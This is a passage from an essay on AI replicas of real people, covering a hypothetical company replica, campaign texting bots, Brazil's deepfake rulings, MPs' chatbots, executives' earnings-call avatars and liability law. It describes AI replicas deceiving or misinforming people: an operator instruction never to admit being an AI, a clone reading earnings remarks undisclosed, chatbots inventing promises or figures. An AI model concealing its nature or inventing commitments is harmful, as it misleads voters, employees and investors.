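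Martin then writes, "Hang on, is this actually you, Joan?" The replica answers, "No, I'm an AI imitating Joan. The company says she agreed to this, but she isn't in this chat and hasn't approved my answers." Nothing suggests that Martin is playing a game, so the model tells him that it's an AI and that Pruitt isn't there. It attributes the claim of permission to the company because the system prompt is its only evidence that she agreed.

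"Can you at least promise that my team will keep its training budget?" Martin asks. The replica answers, "I can't make promises for Joan. The head of service can tell you what the company has decided." The model refuses this one request but keeps the role. Pruitt's record rules out promises, and Martin might turn down another job because of one, even though he knows he's talking to an AI. The model should also leave out anything like "I know Joan values training," which he could take as a hint.

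Martin next asks whether Pruitt would support a four-day week. Her record neither allows nor excludes the subject, and the retrieval software finds only a 2019 speech in which she praised flexible hours. The replica answers, "I can't find anything from Joan about a four-day week. She praised flexible hours in a 2019 speech, but I'd be guessing if I went further. Her office can ask her." The model may quote the speech because the record allows it to use her past speeches. It could write a convincing answer in her style, and might guess right, but Martin would probably repeat the guess to his team as her opinion.

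That evening, the communications office decides that the replica sounds too impersonal and adds a line to the system prompt: "Never admit to being an AI." Martin returns the next morning and asks, "Is it really you today?" The replica answers, "No, it's still the AI. Joan isn't here." Pruitt agreed to be imitated, but she can't consent on Martin's behalf to deceiving him. Anthropic's rule clearly forbids the replica from denying that it is an AI. OpenAI's Model Spec is less clear, though the company's usage policies prohibit deceit.

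The model can follow the harmless part of that instruction by not bringing up AI in every reply. If the office had asked the model for help with the prompt, the model should have objected and suggested "Don't mention being an AI unless somebody asks or seems confused." If the whole prompt were designed to make Martin believe he had reached Pruitt, the model should refuse to play her.

### What to do in each case

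This table applies the three conditions and adds an outside check when the stakes are high. If more than one row fits, the model should follow the most cautious one.

| What the model sees | Decision | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed permission, a clear scope and no order to hide the AI; mistakes would do little damage | Accept | Plays the role within the scope, and gives a short notice if the prompt mentions no label |
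| Claimed permission but no scope | Accept narrowly and flag | Sticks to what the person has said publicly, makes no commitments, and asks for a scope if the deployer is still setting up |
| A living person's name but no mention of permission | Flag | Asks the deployer; until it gets an answer, describes the person's views in the third person |
| A record of refusal, withdrawal or expiry | Refuse | Declines the role and names the reason |
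| A sincere question about whether it's an AI or the real person | Accept, with a truthful answer | Answers both questions, then continues |
| A request for a promise, or an excluded subject | Refuse that request | Explains that it can't speak for the person on this and names someone who can |
| A subject that the record doesn't mention | Flag | Quotes any relevant permitted source with its date, and doesn't guess |
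| An order never to admit being an AI | Refuse the order and flag | Answers truthfully; refuses the whole role if it depends on deception |
| A role in which a false claim could cost someone their savings, their health or their vote | Refuse until someone checks | Waits for confirmation from outside the conversation |

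## Replicas of candidates and officeholders

Ruth Adair's campaign replica needs tighter limits than Joan Pruitt's replica, because a wrong answer from it can lead someone to cast a vote they can't take back. If Pruitt's replica misleads an employee, Pruitt Valve can find that employee and correct the mistake. But if someone votes for Adair because her replica said she would build a bypass, no court is likely to make her build it.

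Voters also judge the person. Someone who argues with a candidate for ten minutes learns whether she is patient, knows the subject and can admit that somebody else has a point. Arguing with her replica mostly tests the language model. This matters less at Pruitt Valve, where an employee asking about small valves wants the reason for the decision and probably doesn't care about Pruitt's temper.

A voter misled by a candidate's replica also affects the other people the winner will govern. Even a voter who enjoys the illusion of talking to the candidate can't consent to the deception on their neighbors' behalf.

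Adair's opponent can answer her speeches and reporters can check them, but neither can see what her replica tells thousands of voters one at a time. Only her campaign has the transcripts, and it has little reason to publish them.

### Texting bots in the 2026 midterms

*Some are raising ethical concerns about political text messages using AI* (Javaid, 2026) describes companies that train bots to sound like candidates and text with thousands of American voters at once. Akillion's customers run their own bots, and many of those customers were running for office. Convos worked with 10 campaigns in 2025. It wanted at least 100 for the 2026 midterms and had about half that number by July. Vector Political had sent two and a half million texts that year. Experts told Javaid that Republicans were adopting AI faster than Democrats. It's hard to establish how many campaigns used these bots, and vendors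 say their clients don't like to talk about it.

Eric Wilson, a Republican strategist who trains campaigns to use AI, says a human almost always writes and sends the first text, and the AI takes over when the voter replies. Convos seems to work differently. *A Startup Wants Voters to Text With an AI Agent*, in Campaigns & Elections, reports that the campaign supplies the candidate's biography, policies and events, and the AI agent sends the "starter texts" itself.

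The bot is more misleading because a person starts the conversation. The voter then has good reason to think a person is texting, and nothing on the screen changes when the AI takes over.

Some of these bots aren't replicas. Tom Carroll, who runs Convos, calls his product "the greatest volunteer you've ever had." A bot that introduces itself as the campaign's AI assistant can describe Adair's views in the third person, while one that writes "I'm Ruth, and I'll fix that road" is speaking as her. A campaign should choose the assistant, because the voter gets the same information from both and the first person adds only the impression that Adair is there. Neither could run on OpenAI's models, because the ban that stopped Dean.Bot covers campaign chatbots in general.

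Vector's Marty Santalucia told Javaid that 5–10% of people respond to the texts, and that 10–20% of those exchange ten or more. If a campaign texts 100,000 different people once, those rates give:

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| People who reply | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| People who exchange ten or more texts | 500 | 2,000 |

Long conversations therefore involve between 0.5% and 2% of the people texted. Santalucia also says Vector's 2.5 million texts led to 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%, so he may be counting only the longer ones.

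Even 500 voters could decide a close local race, and 2,000 conversations are more than most campaigns will read. Reading them at two minutes each would take a staff member about 67 hours. Suppose Adair's bot invents a promise in one of every 200 conversations, or ten of the 2,000. A staff member who reads 100 at random has about a 60% chance of missing all ten, and would have to read more than 500 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. The campaign would do better to search every transcript for promises and write to each voter who received one. It could also put the same bot on a public web page, where reporters and opponents could question it, though they wouldn't know what it had told anybody else.

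The bots also record what each voter wants, and campaigns use this to shape later messages. If a woman tells "Ruth" that she's worried about her son's school, Adair herself may never hear of it, but the campaign will, and the next text may well be about schools.

### Who should tell the voter, and when

Campaigns in California and North Dakota must tell recipients in the first message if they're texting with a virtual assistant, Javaid reports, and New Jersey may soon require campaigns to disclose when they use generative AI to give voters election information. The first-message requirement is stricter than California's general bot law, which punishes only deployers who intend to mislead. Campaigns should follow the stricter rule even where it doesn't apply, since the disclosure takes only one sentence.

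"First message" is ambiguous when a human sends the opening text and a bot answers the replies, as is usual. If it means the bot's first message, the voter has already replied to what looked like a person. The safest course is to put the notice in the human's opening text: "This is Ruth Adair's campaign. If you reply, an AI will answer. Ruth won't see it first." The bot should identify itself again in its first reply, because people forget and some will answer days later.

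Josh Justice, chief executive of the texting company Peerly, doesn't think it's ethical to use generative AI to communicate with voters. He told Javaid that a disclaimer would make it "a lot better" but would defeat the purpose. He may mean that campaigns took up texting so that people could talk to people, and that a disclaimer would let voters know they weren't talking to a person. Nathan Rifkin of Scale to Win, which works for progressive campaigns, worries that people can lead a chatbot into saying "some pretty horrific things" in the candidate's voice.

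Justice and Rifkin both sell conventional campaign tools, so they have a commercial reason to dislike the bots. Andrew Missey, who co-founded the bot seller Convos, has the opposite interest. He told Campaigns & Elections that some voters have longer and more meaningful conversations when they know they're talking to an AI. He called this evidence anecdotal, and at the time Convos only encouraged its clients to disclose. A campaign could easily test his claim by disclosing the AI in a random half of its opening texts and comparing the replies. If far fewer voters reply to the texts with the disclosure, many of the campaign's earlier conversations depended on voters not realizing they were talking to an AI.

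Stefanie Party, a Cleveland resident who was getting up to five political texts a day, told Javaid that even with a personalized AI she'd have "no idea who's on the other side of that." A label would show her that software is writing, but she'd also need to know which campaign had set it up.

### American election law

American election law places few limits on a candidate's replica of herself. Federal law prohibits a campaign from fraudulently claiming to speak for a rival, which Adair's replica doesn't do. Minnesota's 2023 law on election deepfakes covered only those made without the consent of the person shown. Adair's replica could therefore show her giving a speech she never gave, as long as she consented.

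California went further in 2024 with AB 2839, which restricted materially deceptive audio and images of candidates around elections. The law exempted candidates who portrayed themselves doing or saying things they hadn't, as long as they included a notice that the content had been manipulated. A federal judge struck the law down in August 2025 for violating the First Amendment. The plaintiffs included the maker of a parody video of Kamala Harris. The ruling makes it doubtful that any American state could ban authorized replicas outright.

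California separately requires disclaimers on some AI-made campaign ads. Adam Silver, who chairs the state's campaign regulator, said in *Q&A* (Greenwood, 2026) that AI is not inherently bad, but that the public should get a disclosure when campaigns use it to deceive. He acknowledged that a disclaimer affects speech because it becomes "an intermediary between the recipient and the speaker," and cited the consultants' experiment in which a label made voters trust a mock ad less. This effect on speech is easier to defend for a conversational replica, where the model already comes between the voter and the candidate, than for an avatar that reads the candidate's own script.

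### Jair Bolsonaro's avatar

Brazil has much stricter rules, and a 46-second video tested them in 2026. Former President Jair Bolsonaro was serving a 27-year sentence for leading a coup attempt and was under house arrest on humanitarian grounds. Alexandre de Moraes, the Supreme Court justice who oversees the sentence, had banned him from using social media, even through other people. *Uso de IA na disputa divide STF e TSE* (Souza, 2026) reports that Bolsonaro's son Flávio, a senator, then published a letter from his father, and that Moraes responded by banning the release of the former president's political statements in any medium. From July 17 Bolsonaro couldn't receive visitors, and Flávio couldn't visit him for 90 days.

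On July 25, Jair and Flávio Bolsonaro's party held its convention in São Paulo and made Flávio its candidate for president. A giant avatar of Jair, his father, appeared on video and told the crowd, "What you see here is not me" (Stan, 2026, *Brazil banned Bolsonaro from speaking. His AI avatar spoke anyway*). It said that AI was simulating Jair's image and voice, and then that Brazil's future was Flávio as president. The event was also streamed live on YouTube.

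That disclosure was clear and came at the start, so nobody who heard it should have thought that Bolsonaro was speaking. But listeners might well have thought that he had approved the words, and the avatar's use of the first person in "not me" somewhat encouraged that impression.

Moraes gave Bolsonaro's lawyers 48 hours to say whether their client had authorized the video. If Bolsonaro had, Moraes wrote, he had seriously violated the court's order and could go back to a closed prison. If he hadn't, Flávio and the party had disrespected the order and might have made an illegal deepfake.

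The lawyers answered that he hadn't authorized it and couldn't have, because he was cut off from everyone who might have asked him. They added that his sons had used his public image in politics for years without his objecting, which they attributed to the natural trust between a father and his children.

If Bolsonaro's lawyers are right, this replica was unauthorized. Even if he trusted his sons to print his face on posters, that would not be consent to a new speech in his voice. His silence afterwards isn't evidence that he approved, because a court had forbidden him to make political statements.

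José Jance Marques, a lawyer who researches AI at the University of Brasília, told Souza that the video couldn't exist without Bolsonaro's participation, because cloning platforms make the person being cloned read phrases and codes live. His inference holds only if the video's makers used a product with such a check. Several products had none in 2025, and there are plenty of public recordings of the former president to copy. Marques also pointed out that platforms keep records of what they generate and can share them with the electoral court. Those records would be better evidence than his inference or the lawyers' denial.

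Flávio's lawyers called the avatar a "technological puppet" with visible watermarks and compared it to the paper puppets and masks that Brazilian campaigns have long used. In August he argued that this use of AI doesn't require the approval of the person portrayed, according to Jornal de Brasília's *Flávio Bolsonaro defende ao TSE uso de IA sem aval de pessoa* (2026). The comparison with a mask is weak because a mask doesn't speak in the voice of the person it depicts.

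Parties allied with President Lula, Flávio's opponent, asked the Superior Electoral Court (TSE) for an urgent order against the video. On September 1 the court voted 4–3 not to punish Flávio. Kassio Nunes Marques, the court's president, reasoned that the convention was a closed event despite the YouTube broadcast, and that support addressed to party members is not necessarily the same thing ("não se confunde necessariamente") as propaganda addressed to voters (Abrão, *TSE forma maioria para não punir Flávio por vídeo de Bolsonaro*, 2026). The three dissenters thought that even if the video was lawful in the hall, streaming it live on social media was not (Terra, *TSE define critérios para deepfake em campanha, mas não vê ilícito*, 2026).

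The dissenters have the stronger argument here. A party that streams its convention on YouTube wants the public to watch, and a 46-second endorsement is the part most likely to circulate afterwards. Under the majority's ruling, streaming doesn't automatically turn an endorsement at a convention into propaganda, but judges still have to consider its content, language, audience and context, so a future case could come out differently.

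The court also defined deepfakes for future cases. A deepfake must be synthetic, realistic enough to confuse a voter, and made to create or alter the image or voice of a living, dead or fictional person. Stylized avatars and caricatures that don't look real fall outside the definition. AP (2026) reports that the court adopted this definition by 5–2, while Meio News' *TSE define condições para conteúdo de IA ser considerado deepfake* (2026) reports the 5–2 vote as being on a second point, that the ban applies only to electoral propaganda. Both accounts are probably right, because Meio News names justices Villas Bôas Cueva and Azevedo Marques as the two dissenters, and Terra reports that both also wanted a broader definition.

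### A ban that permission can't lift

Under the court's own rules, a campaign deepfake would have been illegal even if Bolsonaro had agreed to it. Article 9-C, which TSE's *Resolução nº 23.732* (2024) introduced, bans synthetic audio or video that creates, replaces or alters a person's image or voice to help or harm a candidacy. The ban applies even with authorization ("ainda que mediante autorização"), and a candidate can lose their registration or seat over a violation. The court revised its AI rules in March 2026 with TSE's *Resolução nº 23.755* (2026) but left this ban unchanged. Moraes's order therefore described deepfakes too narrowly, as content made without the person's express authorization.

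The article has no exception for labeled content either. Stan suggested that being open about the avatar avoided Brazil's rules, but two months earlier the TSE had upheld a fine against Evandro Leitão, a candidate for mayor of Fortaleza, for posting a TikTok video in which Barack Obama, Taylor Swift, Tom Cruise and Cristiano Ronaldo appeared to endorse him. The TSE's unanimous 2026 judgment applied the ban to manipulated video of this kind. The decision under appeal had called the ban "objective," so the TSE didn't need proof that the video could mislead anyone.

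The September ruling is hard to reconcile with this. If a video now counts as a deepfake only when it is realistic enough to confuse voters, a campaign can argue that an avatar that identifies itself as a simulation confuses nobody. The majority didn't have to decide whether Bolsonaro's avatar met that test, because it had already found that the video wasn't propaganda. That finding is also debatable. Article 3-C, another part of the 2024 rules, extends the AI requirements, including Article 9-C, to political content outside the campaign period, where applicable.

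Brazil's rule on chatbots gets less attention but matters more for conversational replicas. Under Article 9-B, campaigns may use labelled chatbots and avatars to communicate with people, but they may not simulate a conversation with the candidate or any other real person. The article doesn't mention permission or realism. If Adair were running in Brazil, the rules would apply to her roughly as follows:

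| What Adair's campaign does, with her permission | Allowed in Brazil? |
|---|---|
| A realistic avatar reads her approved script in a campaign ad | No, and a label probably doesn't help |
| A cartoon Adair reads the same script | Yes, with a label |
| A chatbot describes her views in the third person | Apparently yes, with a label |
| A chatbot answers as Adair | No, even with a label |
| A realistic avatar speaks at her party's convention | Possibly, depending on content, audience and context |
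| Any new AI clip of her appears two days before the vote | No, even with a label |

The last row comes from the March 2026 revision, which the court passed unanimously (Richter, 2026, *Electoral Court approves restrictions on AI use in 2026 elections*). From 72 hours before the vote until 24 hours after it, the revision bans publishing new AI content that shows candidates or public figures. Opponents would have little time to answer a misleading clip released just before the vote, and courts would have little time to rule on it.

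The revision also prohibits AI providers from recommending a candidate, even if the user asks. A provider would therefore find it hard to run a version of the third-person chatbot that urged people to vote for Adair. All these rules are easier to enforce on public posts than in private chats. The Rio Times describes messaging as an unresolved problem, since WhatsApp and Telegram are the main channels for political content in Brazil.

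A ban that ignores permission has a good basis in principle, because the right not to be deceived belongs to voters and a candidate can't waive it for them. It's also much easier to apply. A court with a few weeks before an election doesn't have to establish consent, which could mean finding out what a man under house arrest told his sons, and nobody has an incentive to produce signed permission afterwards. The ban helps voters too, because any realistic clone in a campaign ad is a sign that something is wrong. Voters who see authorized clones every day have less reason to doubt a forged one.

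The main weakness of the ban is that it treats harmless and dangerous replicas alike. An avatar that delivers Adair's approved script under a clear label leaves voters with very few false beliefs. If Jennifer Wexton had run for office in Brazil, the ban could have kept her cloned voice out of her own ads, because the exception for improving sound quality hardly covers rebuilding a voice. The realism test also steers campaigns towards cartoons, although a cartoon can make a false promise as easily as a lifelike replica can. In *Deepfake e Inteligência Artificial generativa*, the electoral law specialists Coura, Liz and Gomes also argue that the rules treat similar cases inconsistently, because generative AI can now make from scratch what deepfakes used to make by altering a real video.

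### Imran Khan's notes

A ban also gives more power to a government that has jailed an opponent. Imran Khan, Pakistan's former prime minister, was in prison in December 2023, and television channels largely kept him off the air. His party played a four-minute speech in his cloned voice at an online rally. AFP reported that Khan had sent notes through his lawyers, that the party had expanded them in his style, and that a caption described the result as an AI voice based on his notes. After the February 2024 election, the party released a victory speech in the same voice.

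The caption was better than most because it identified the AI and the source of the words. But listeners couldn't tell whether Khan had read the finished text, and they couldn't ask him. "Based on his notes" could describe a lightly edited speech or one written mostly by the party. A party in this position should publish the notes with the speech, unless that would endanger the prisoner.

Khan's case is a weaker argument against a ban than it first appears, because a colleague could have read his notes aloud and told supporters everything he wanted them to know. They would have lost the sound of his voice, which has real political force, but much of that force comes from the feeling that he is present. Bolsonaro had no such alternative, because Moraes had banned his political statements in any medium. Whether a court should be able to silence a convicted politician is a serious question that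 neither a rule about AI nor a replica can resolve.

On balance, Brazil's ban on chatbots that pose as candidates is easier to justify than its ban on realistic video. No candidate can approve thousands of replies in advance, her opponents can't see them, and voters can get the same facts from a bot that doesn't claim to be her. For scripted video, requiring a label and a signed copy of the script, published with the ad, would protect voters nearly as well as a ban and still let people like Wexton use replicas. A country with many forgeries and slow courts could reasonably prefer a ban because it is simpler.

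### Mark Sewards and his constituents

Officeholders answer letters from the public without directly asking for votes. Mark Sewards got more than 6,000 messages in his first three months as an MP and told the BBC that one person couldn't answer them all. In August 2025 he released his chatbot as a prototype. Min reports that Neural Voice, a company in Leeds, built it from recordings of him in Parliament, his social media and his earlier correspondence with constituents. The correspondence needs care because letters to an MP can contain details of other people's debts, illnesses and immigration problems.

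In *Mark Sewards, a British politician made an AI clone of himself*, Miller recounts that the chatbot greeted a Washington Post reporter in a voice very like the MP's: "Hi, I'm AI Mark Sewards, Labour MP for Leeds South West and Morley." The word "AI" makes this partly a good label, but the chatbot also claims to be the MP. "I'm an AI that answers questions for Mark Sewards" would be just as short and wouldn't claim his job.

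Miller found no outright mistakes in several conversations with the chatbot, though a few chats with one reporter are weak evidence that it never makes any. Its answers were clunky and evasive. It named education, transport and the cost of living as its priorities, but when asked what mattered most to Sewards's constituents, it replied that it didn't have that information. It supported a two-state solution for Israel and the Palestinians but couldn't give a timeline for British recognition of a Palestinian state, which the prime minister had just announced with conditions. It would discuss Leeds United, but not Donald Trump or the prime minister. The evasions are mostly a good thing, since a chatbot that guessed at Sewards's views on Trump would commit him to something he may never have said.

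The artificial Mark gave a misleading answer when Miller asked whether it ever disagreed with the real one. It replied that as an AI it had no disagreements and that its role was to represent his views, so a constituent could easily conclude that it always gets them right. It would have been more accurate to say that it sometimes gets them wrong and that his office can check its answers.

Members of the public objected at once. One told Sewards that the chatbot made him "even more inaccessible to your constituents than you already are," while others called it lazy or worried about its energy use. Jeremy Smith, who runs Neural Voice, argues that it gives far more people access to the MP's office. Both sides could be right, since the chatbot helps someone who wants to check at midnight what Sewards thinks about a bus route, but hurts someone with a complicated housing case if it makes a caseworker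 harder to reach. Sewards presents it as one more option, so his office should make sure that people who use it don't wait longer for a human than those who write.

Others have used replicas more narrowly. Min mentions that the mayor of Yokosuka, a Japanese city with a large American naval base, made an avatar to communicate better with the thousands of English-speaking personnel there. They gain a lot from hearing him in their own language, and as foreigners they can't vote in his elections.

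| | Who agreed | Who chose the words | What the audience learned | Who can check what it said |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsonaro's avatar | Nobody, according to his lawyers | Whoever wrote the script | That it was an AI simulation | Anyone |
| Khan's prison speech | Khan, who sent notes | His party, from the notes | That it was an AI voice based on notes | Anyone, but not against the notes |
| Sewards's chatbot | Sewards | The model | That it was "AI Mark" | The MP's office |
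| A texting bot that speaks as the candidate | The candidate or campaign | The model | Depends on the state and the campaign | The campaign |

During an election, questions to Sewards's chatbot about his record would become questions about whether to re-elect him, and his office would be running something close to a campaign bot. The chatbot's greeting would also become false, because British MPs stop being MPs when Parliament is dissolved. The simplest fix is to switch the chatbot off on the day of dissolution and send its visitors to a human caseworker until the result is known.

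## Replicas of executives

A chief executive's replica has no natural date to switch off, because investors expect to hear from her every quarter and employees work for her all year. Mark Sewards's office, by contrast, can switch his chatbot off on the day Parliament dissolves. Investors and employees also act on small hints in an executive's tone. An analyst may lower a forecast because she sounded hesitant about a loan, and an employee may drop a project because she sounded bored by it.

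### Four sets of results

On an earnings call, executives read prepared remarks about the latest quarter and then take questions from analysts, who advise investors on the company's shares. Several companies have had an AI replica of an executive read the remarks, and they told listeners about the replica at very different times.

In May 2025, the Swedish payments company Klarna published an 83-second video of its results. An avatar of its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, opened the video with "It's me, or rather my AI avatar," according to AI Magazine's *Klarna*. Klarna hadn't yet listed its shares, and viewers couldn't ask the avatar questions. Siemiatkowski said he delegated the job because he had never met a chief executive who looked forward to earnings reports, according to Edgecliffe-Johnson (2025) in *CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski’s blunt truths about Klarna’s AI-first future*.

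The avatar's AI label was clearer than its account of the results. It summed up the quarter as "100 million consumers, profit, growth." Shibu (2025), in *Klarna’s CEO Used an AI Clone of Himself to Report Quarterly Earnings*, points out that the profit was an adjusted operating figure of $3 million, while Klarna's net loss was $99 million, more than double the loss a year earlier. Viewers who knew they were watching an AI could still get the wrong idea about Klarna's finances, just as they could from a human presenter.

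Zoom told listeners about its avatar before it appeared. In the script Zoom published for its earnings call that same month, the head of investor relations announces, after reading the legal warning about forecasts, that chief executive Eric Yuan "will be debuting his new Custom Avatar." The avatar also identifies itself in its opening lines. It covers new products and customers, and the chief financial officer gives the detailed results and the forecast. According to TechSpot, users of Zoom's avatar tool type what they want it to say, so this was a scripted replica.

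On April 24, 2026, an AI replica of Sam Sidhu, chief executive of the Pennsylvania lender Customers Bank, spoke to investors for nearly half an hour about loans, deposits, a bad apartment-development deal and the promise of AI. Sidhu told listeners only afterward that his "AI clone" had delivered his remarks as a live demonstration, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Pa. bank CEO lets AI clone take over investor call, surprising analysts* (2026).

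Sidhu called this a first for a public company, but Moneywise's *Customers Bank CEO used his AI clone* points out that the games company PlayStudios had done it three years earlier. According to its announcement (PLAYSTUDIOS, 2023), PlayStudios also went further by having AI write the script as well as supply the voices. In the transcript, PLAYSTUDIOS's *MYPS Q1 2023 Earnings Call* (2023), the chief executive's voice gives the year's improvement in one profit margin as 940 basis points (9.4 percentage points), while the finance chief's voice gives it as 930. People make slips like this too, and the transcript itself may contain errors, but a human should catch this kind of mismatch before a clone reads the script to investors.

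| Company | When the audience learned | What the replica delivered |
|---|---|---|
| Zoom, May 2025 | Before the avatar spoke | Product and customer news |
| Klarna, May 2025 | In the avatar's first sentence | A summary of the results |
| PlayStudios, May 2023 | Just before questions | All the results and a higher forecast |
| Customers Bank, April 2026 | After nearly half an hour | The chief executive's remarks, but not the finance chief's |

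### What Sidhu's analysts got wrong

For half an hour, the analysts on the Customers Bank call wrongly believed that Sidhu was reading to them. They seem to have been right that the prepared remarks were his, that he was there to hear the questions, and that he stood by the text. An analyst who only wanted the loan and deposit figures lost nothing by the mistake.

Inderes' *AI, Earnings Calls, and the Limits of Automation* argues that investors judge an executive's composure and credibility as well as the numbers. Sidhu's clone could read the passage about the failed apartment deal as calmly as the passage about AI, so an analyst could not tell from the reading whether he was worried. But the analysts then questioned Sidhu himself, about the apartment loan among other things. The investor feed Barchart prefers this part of any call because the questions are unscripted and can raise topics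 executives would rather avoid.

The deception was therefore real but small, and it mattered most to anyone who hung up before the questions. The bank's shares fell 4% that day and recovered the following Monday, but the price changes don't show how investors felt about the clone, because the bank had also just reported its results.

The surprise also made people doubt a real speaker. Chief financial officer Mark McCollom felt he had to say that his own presentation "was me the whole time." Kelly Motta, an analyst who said she was still recovering from the shock, invited either Sidhu or his AI version to answer. At Zoom, listeners already knew which part the avatar would read, so nobody needed to confirm they were human.

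Inderes, which sells services to investor-relations teams, rejects even a labelled avatar. It calls the practice "Not delegation. Deception," and argues that a chief executive who can't present should send a colleague or publish a written statement. Zoom, however, deceived nobody. Inderes's argument about accountability is stronger, because shareholders are entitled to question the person who runs their company. That is a reason to keep replicas out of the question period, but it matters much less when a replica only reads out a text. Yuan told investors on a later call that his avatar "frees up a lot of my time." Saving time on reading aloud is harmless, but it would be worrying if he spent less time preparing to answer investors' questions.

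Sidhu could have given the same demonstration honestly by first telling the audience, "An AI clone of my voice will read my remarks, which I've approved. I'll take your questions myself."

### Replicas for employees

In April 2026 Meta was building a photorealistic, animated AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to talk to its staff. The Irish Times' *Meta builds AI version of Mark Zuckerberg to interact with staff* (2026), a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, says Zuckerberg was helping to train and test it, which is good evidence that he agreed to it. The training material included his public statements, his tone and his recent thinking on strategy. The project was at an early stage, and the report doesn't mention any notice to employees. They would surely know it was an AI, but they'd also need to know whether Zuckerberg reads their chats and whether he endorses its feedback.

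Employees at Uber built their own replica of the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi. According to Fast Company's *Meet DaraAI* (2026), some teams practise presentations on "Dara AI" before giving them to him, and he said on a podcast that he had heard about it from a team member. The engineers won't share the code with him, according to Briefly, a news aggregator. None of this suggests that he gave permission beforehand. He praised the resulting slides, but that doesn't mean he agreed to the replica's sources, subjects and users.

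The people who rehearse with Dara AI know what it is, so it deceives them much less than an unlabelled replica would. The problem is that Khosrowshahi can't check what it says he would want. If it has learned that he dislikes a certain kind of proposal, teams may drop such proposals before he sees them, even if he has since changed his mind. Uzzi (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg is outsourcing his thinking to AI*, warns more generally that leaders who use AI to remove bottlenecks may also lose the dissent that improves their decisions.

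After budget cuts, Klarna's marketing chief, David Sandström, set up an AI version of himself as a "venting machine" that staff could phone with their complaints, according to HR Grapevine's *Clone wars*. He designed it to be agreeable and apologetic, and told his team why he had set it up, so they knew they were calling an AI. But because the software apologizes to every caller, its apology isn't evidence that Sandström is sorry. And unless staff know whether anyone hears their complaints, they may think they've raised a problem when they haven't.

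### Why staff can't ignore the boss's replica

A company can tell staff that a replica's remarks aren't instructions, as Wade Foster proposed for his bot at Zapier, but staff may follow them anyway. Suppose Joan Pruitt's replica tells an engineer, "I'd have expected us to sell the old tooling by now." The engineer knows it's an AI and thinks there's a 30% chance that Pruitt herself feels this way. Arranging a sale would take two days, which he'd waste if she doesn't. If she does and he ignores the remark, he could miss a promotion that he values at 40 days' pay.

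The expected loss from ignoring the remark is 0.3 × 40, or 12 days, so he arranges the sale. He'd do the same at any probability above 5% (2 ÷ 40). A notice that lowers his estimate from 90% to 30% makes his belief more accurate without changing what he does. These numbers are invented, but the imbalance is common, because a junior employee usually loses more by disappointing the boss than by doing unnecessary work. He also can't easily ask Pruitt whether she meant it, since he'd have to admit he needed to ask.

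Pruitt Valve would do better to make it less risky for employees to ignore the replica. Kenny Pyle, an analyst at the human-resources association SHRM, asks whom an employee should follow if the chief executive's clone and their manager disagree. The employee should always follow the manager. The company should put this in writing, and Pruitt should say it herself, because employees will want to hear from her that nobody will hold it against them if they do.

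A company may not need a replica of its chief executive. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, told Axios that he probably wouldn't clone himself. Box is instead working on agents that draw on a whole company's knowledge. An employee who wants to know why Pruitt Valve is dropping small valves could get the same facts from such an agent as from a replica, without wondering what the chief executive was hinting at.

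### Who answers for what a replica says

A customer may want to hold a company to what a replica of its executive said. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company can be bound by someone it never authorized if its conduct led an outsider to reasonably believe that this person could act for it.

Suppose Pruitt's replica on the company's public website offers a plant manager 15% off an order of 500 valves. Pruitt Valve gave the replica the name, title and voice of the person customers would most expect to have power over prices. The plant manager would know the offer was worthless if she saw the label "This AI can't agree prices" in time. The label "This is an AI" wouldn't be enough, because companies do let software quote prices.

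The standard American summary of agency law, the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, treats computer programs as tools of the people who use them, not as agents. A court might therefore treat the offer as the company's own statement without considering authority. Most US states also let software form a contract even if no human reviewed it. Pruitt herself normally wouldn't owe the discount, just as she wouldn't if she had signed the order for the company.

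In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline in effect argued that the chatbot on its website was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt had sued because the chatbot told him, after his grandmother died, that he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Air Canada didn't allow claims after travel, as explained on another page of its website that the chatbot had linked to.

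The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission." It held that Air Canada was responsible for everything on its website and had to take reasonable care that the chatbot was accurate. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the site was more reliable than another. He received about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. It based this one on negligent misrepresentation (carelessly giving false information that someone reasonably relies on), not on apparent authority. A company whose replica speaks as its chief executive may be in a worse position than Air Canada, because customers have more reason to believe the head of a company than an anonymous chatbot. Publishing the correct policy on another page probably won't help the company much.

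### Securities law

Rule 10b-5, the main US rule against securities fraud, prohibits false statements about material facts, which are those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. It also prohibits half-truths, which mislead by leaving something out. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024) that pure silence doesn't violate the rule's ban on misleading statements. Whoever sues must also prove that the speaker meant to deceive or, in most courts, was reckless. A case over Sidhu's half hour would be weak, since few investors would trade differently because a clone had read an approved text.

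A clone doesn't protect an executive from liability if the text it reads is false. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), the Supreme Court held that the "maker" of a statement is whoever has ultimate authority over its content and whether to communicate it. The court gave the example of a speechwriter, who drafts the words while the speaker controls them. An executive who approves a script is its maker, even if a person or clone reads it aloud for him. This largely answers Inderes' question about who is responsible if an avatar misleads investors.

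The test for who made a statement works less well for a conversational replica, because nobody chooses its words before investors hear them. The company is the most plausible maker, since it chose to let software speak in its name. The law on this is unsettled, so companies should avoid using these replicas to talk to investors.

Another US rule, Regulation FD (for "fair disclosure"), restricts what listed companies may tell some investors before others. If a company gives material unpublished information to analysts, fund managers or shareholders who might trade on it, it must give everyone else the same information. A private chat with a replica doesn't meet this requirement, unlike an earnings call that anyone can join.

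### One investor gets a figure

Suppose Pruitt Valve is listed in New York and puts a labelled conversational replica of Pruitt on its investor page, with her permission. Pruitt Valve has publicly forecast quarterly earnings of $1.05 to $1.15 a share. At 3 p.m. on a Tuesday, a fund manager asks the replica whether the company is on track. The replica answers, "We're heading for about $1.30." The fund buys 50,000 shares at $40 each.

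Nobody approved that figure, but what the company should do next depends on where it came from.

| | The figure is real | The figure is invented |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Draft accounts that somebody left in the replica's archive | The language model |
| Later result | $1.30 a share; the price rises to $44 | $1.10 a share; the price slips to $39 |
| Effect on the fund | Gains $200,000, while others sold without knowing | Loses $50,000 |
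| Main legal problem | Selective disclosure | A false statement about earnings |
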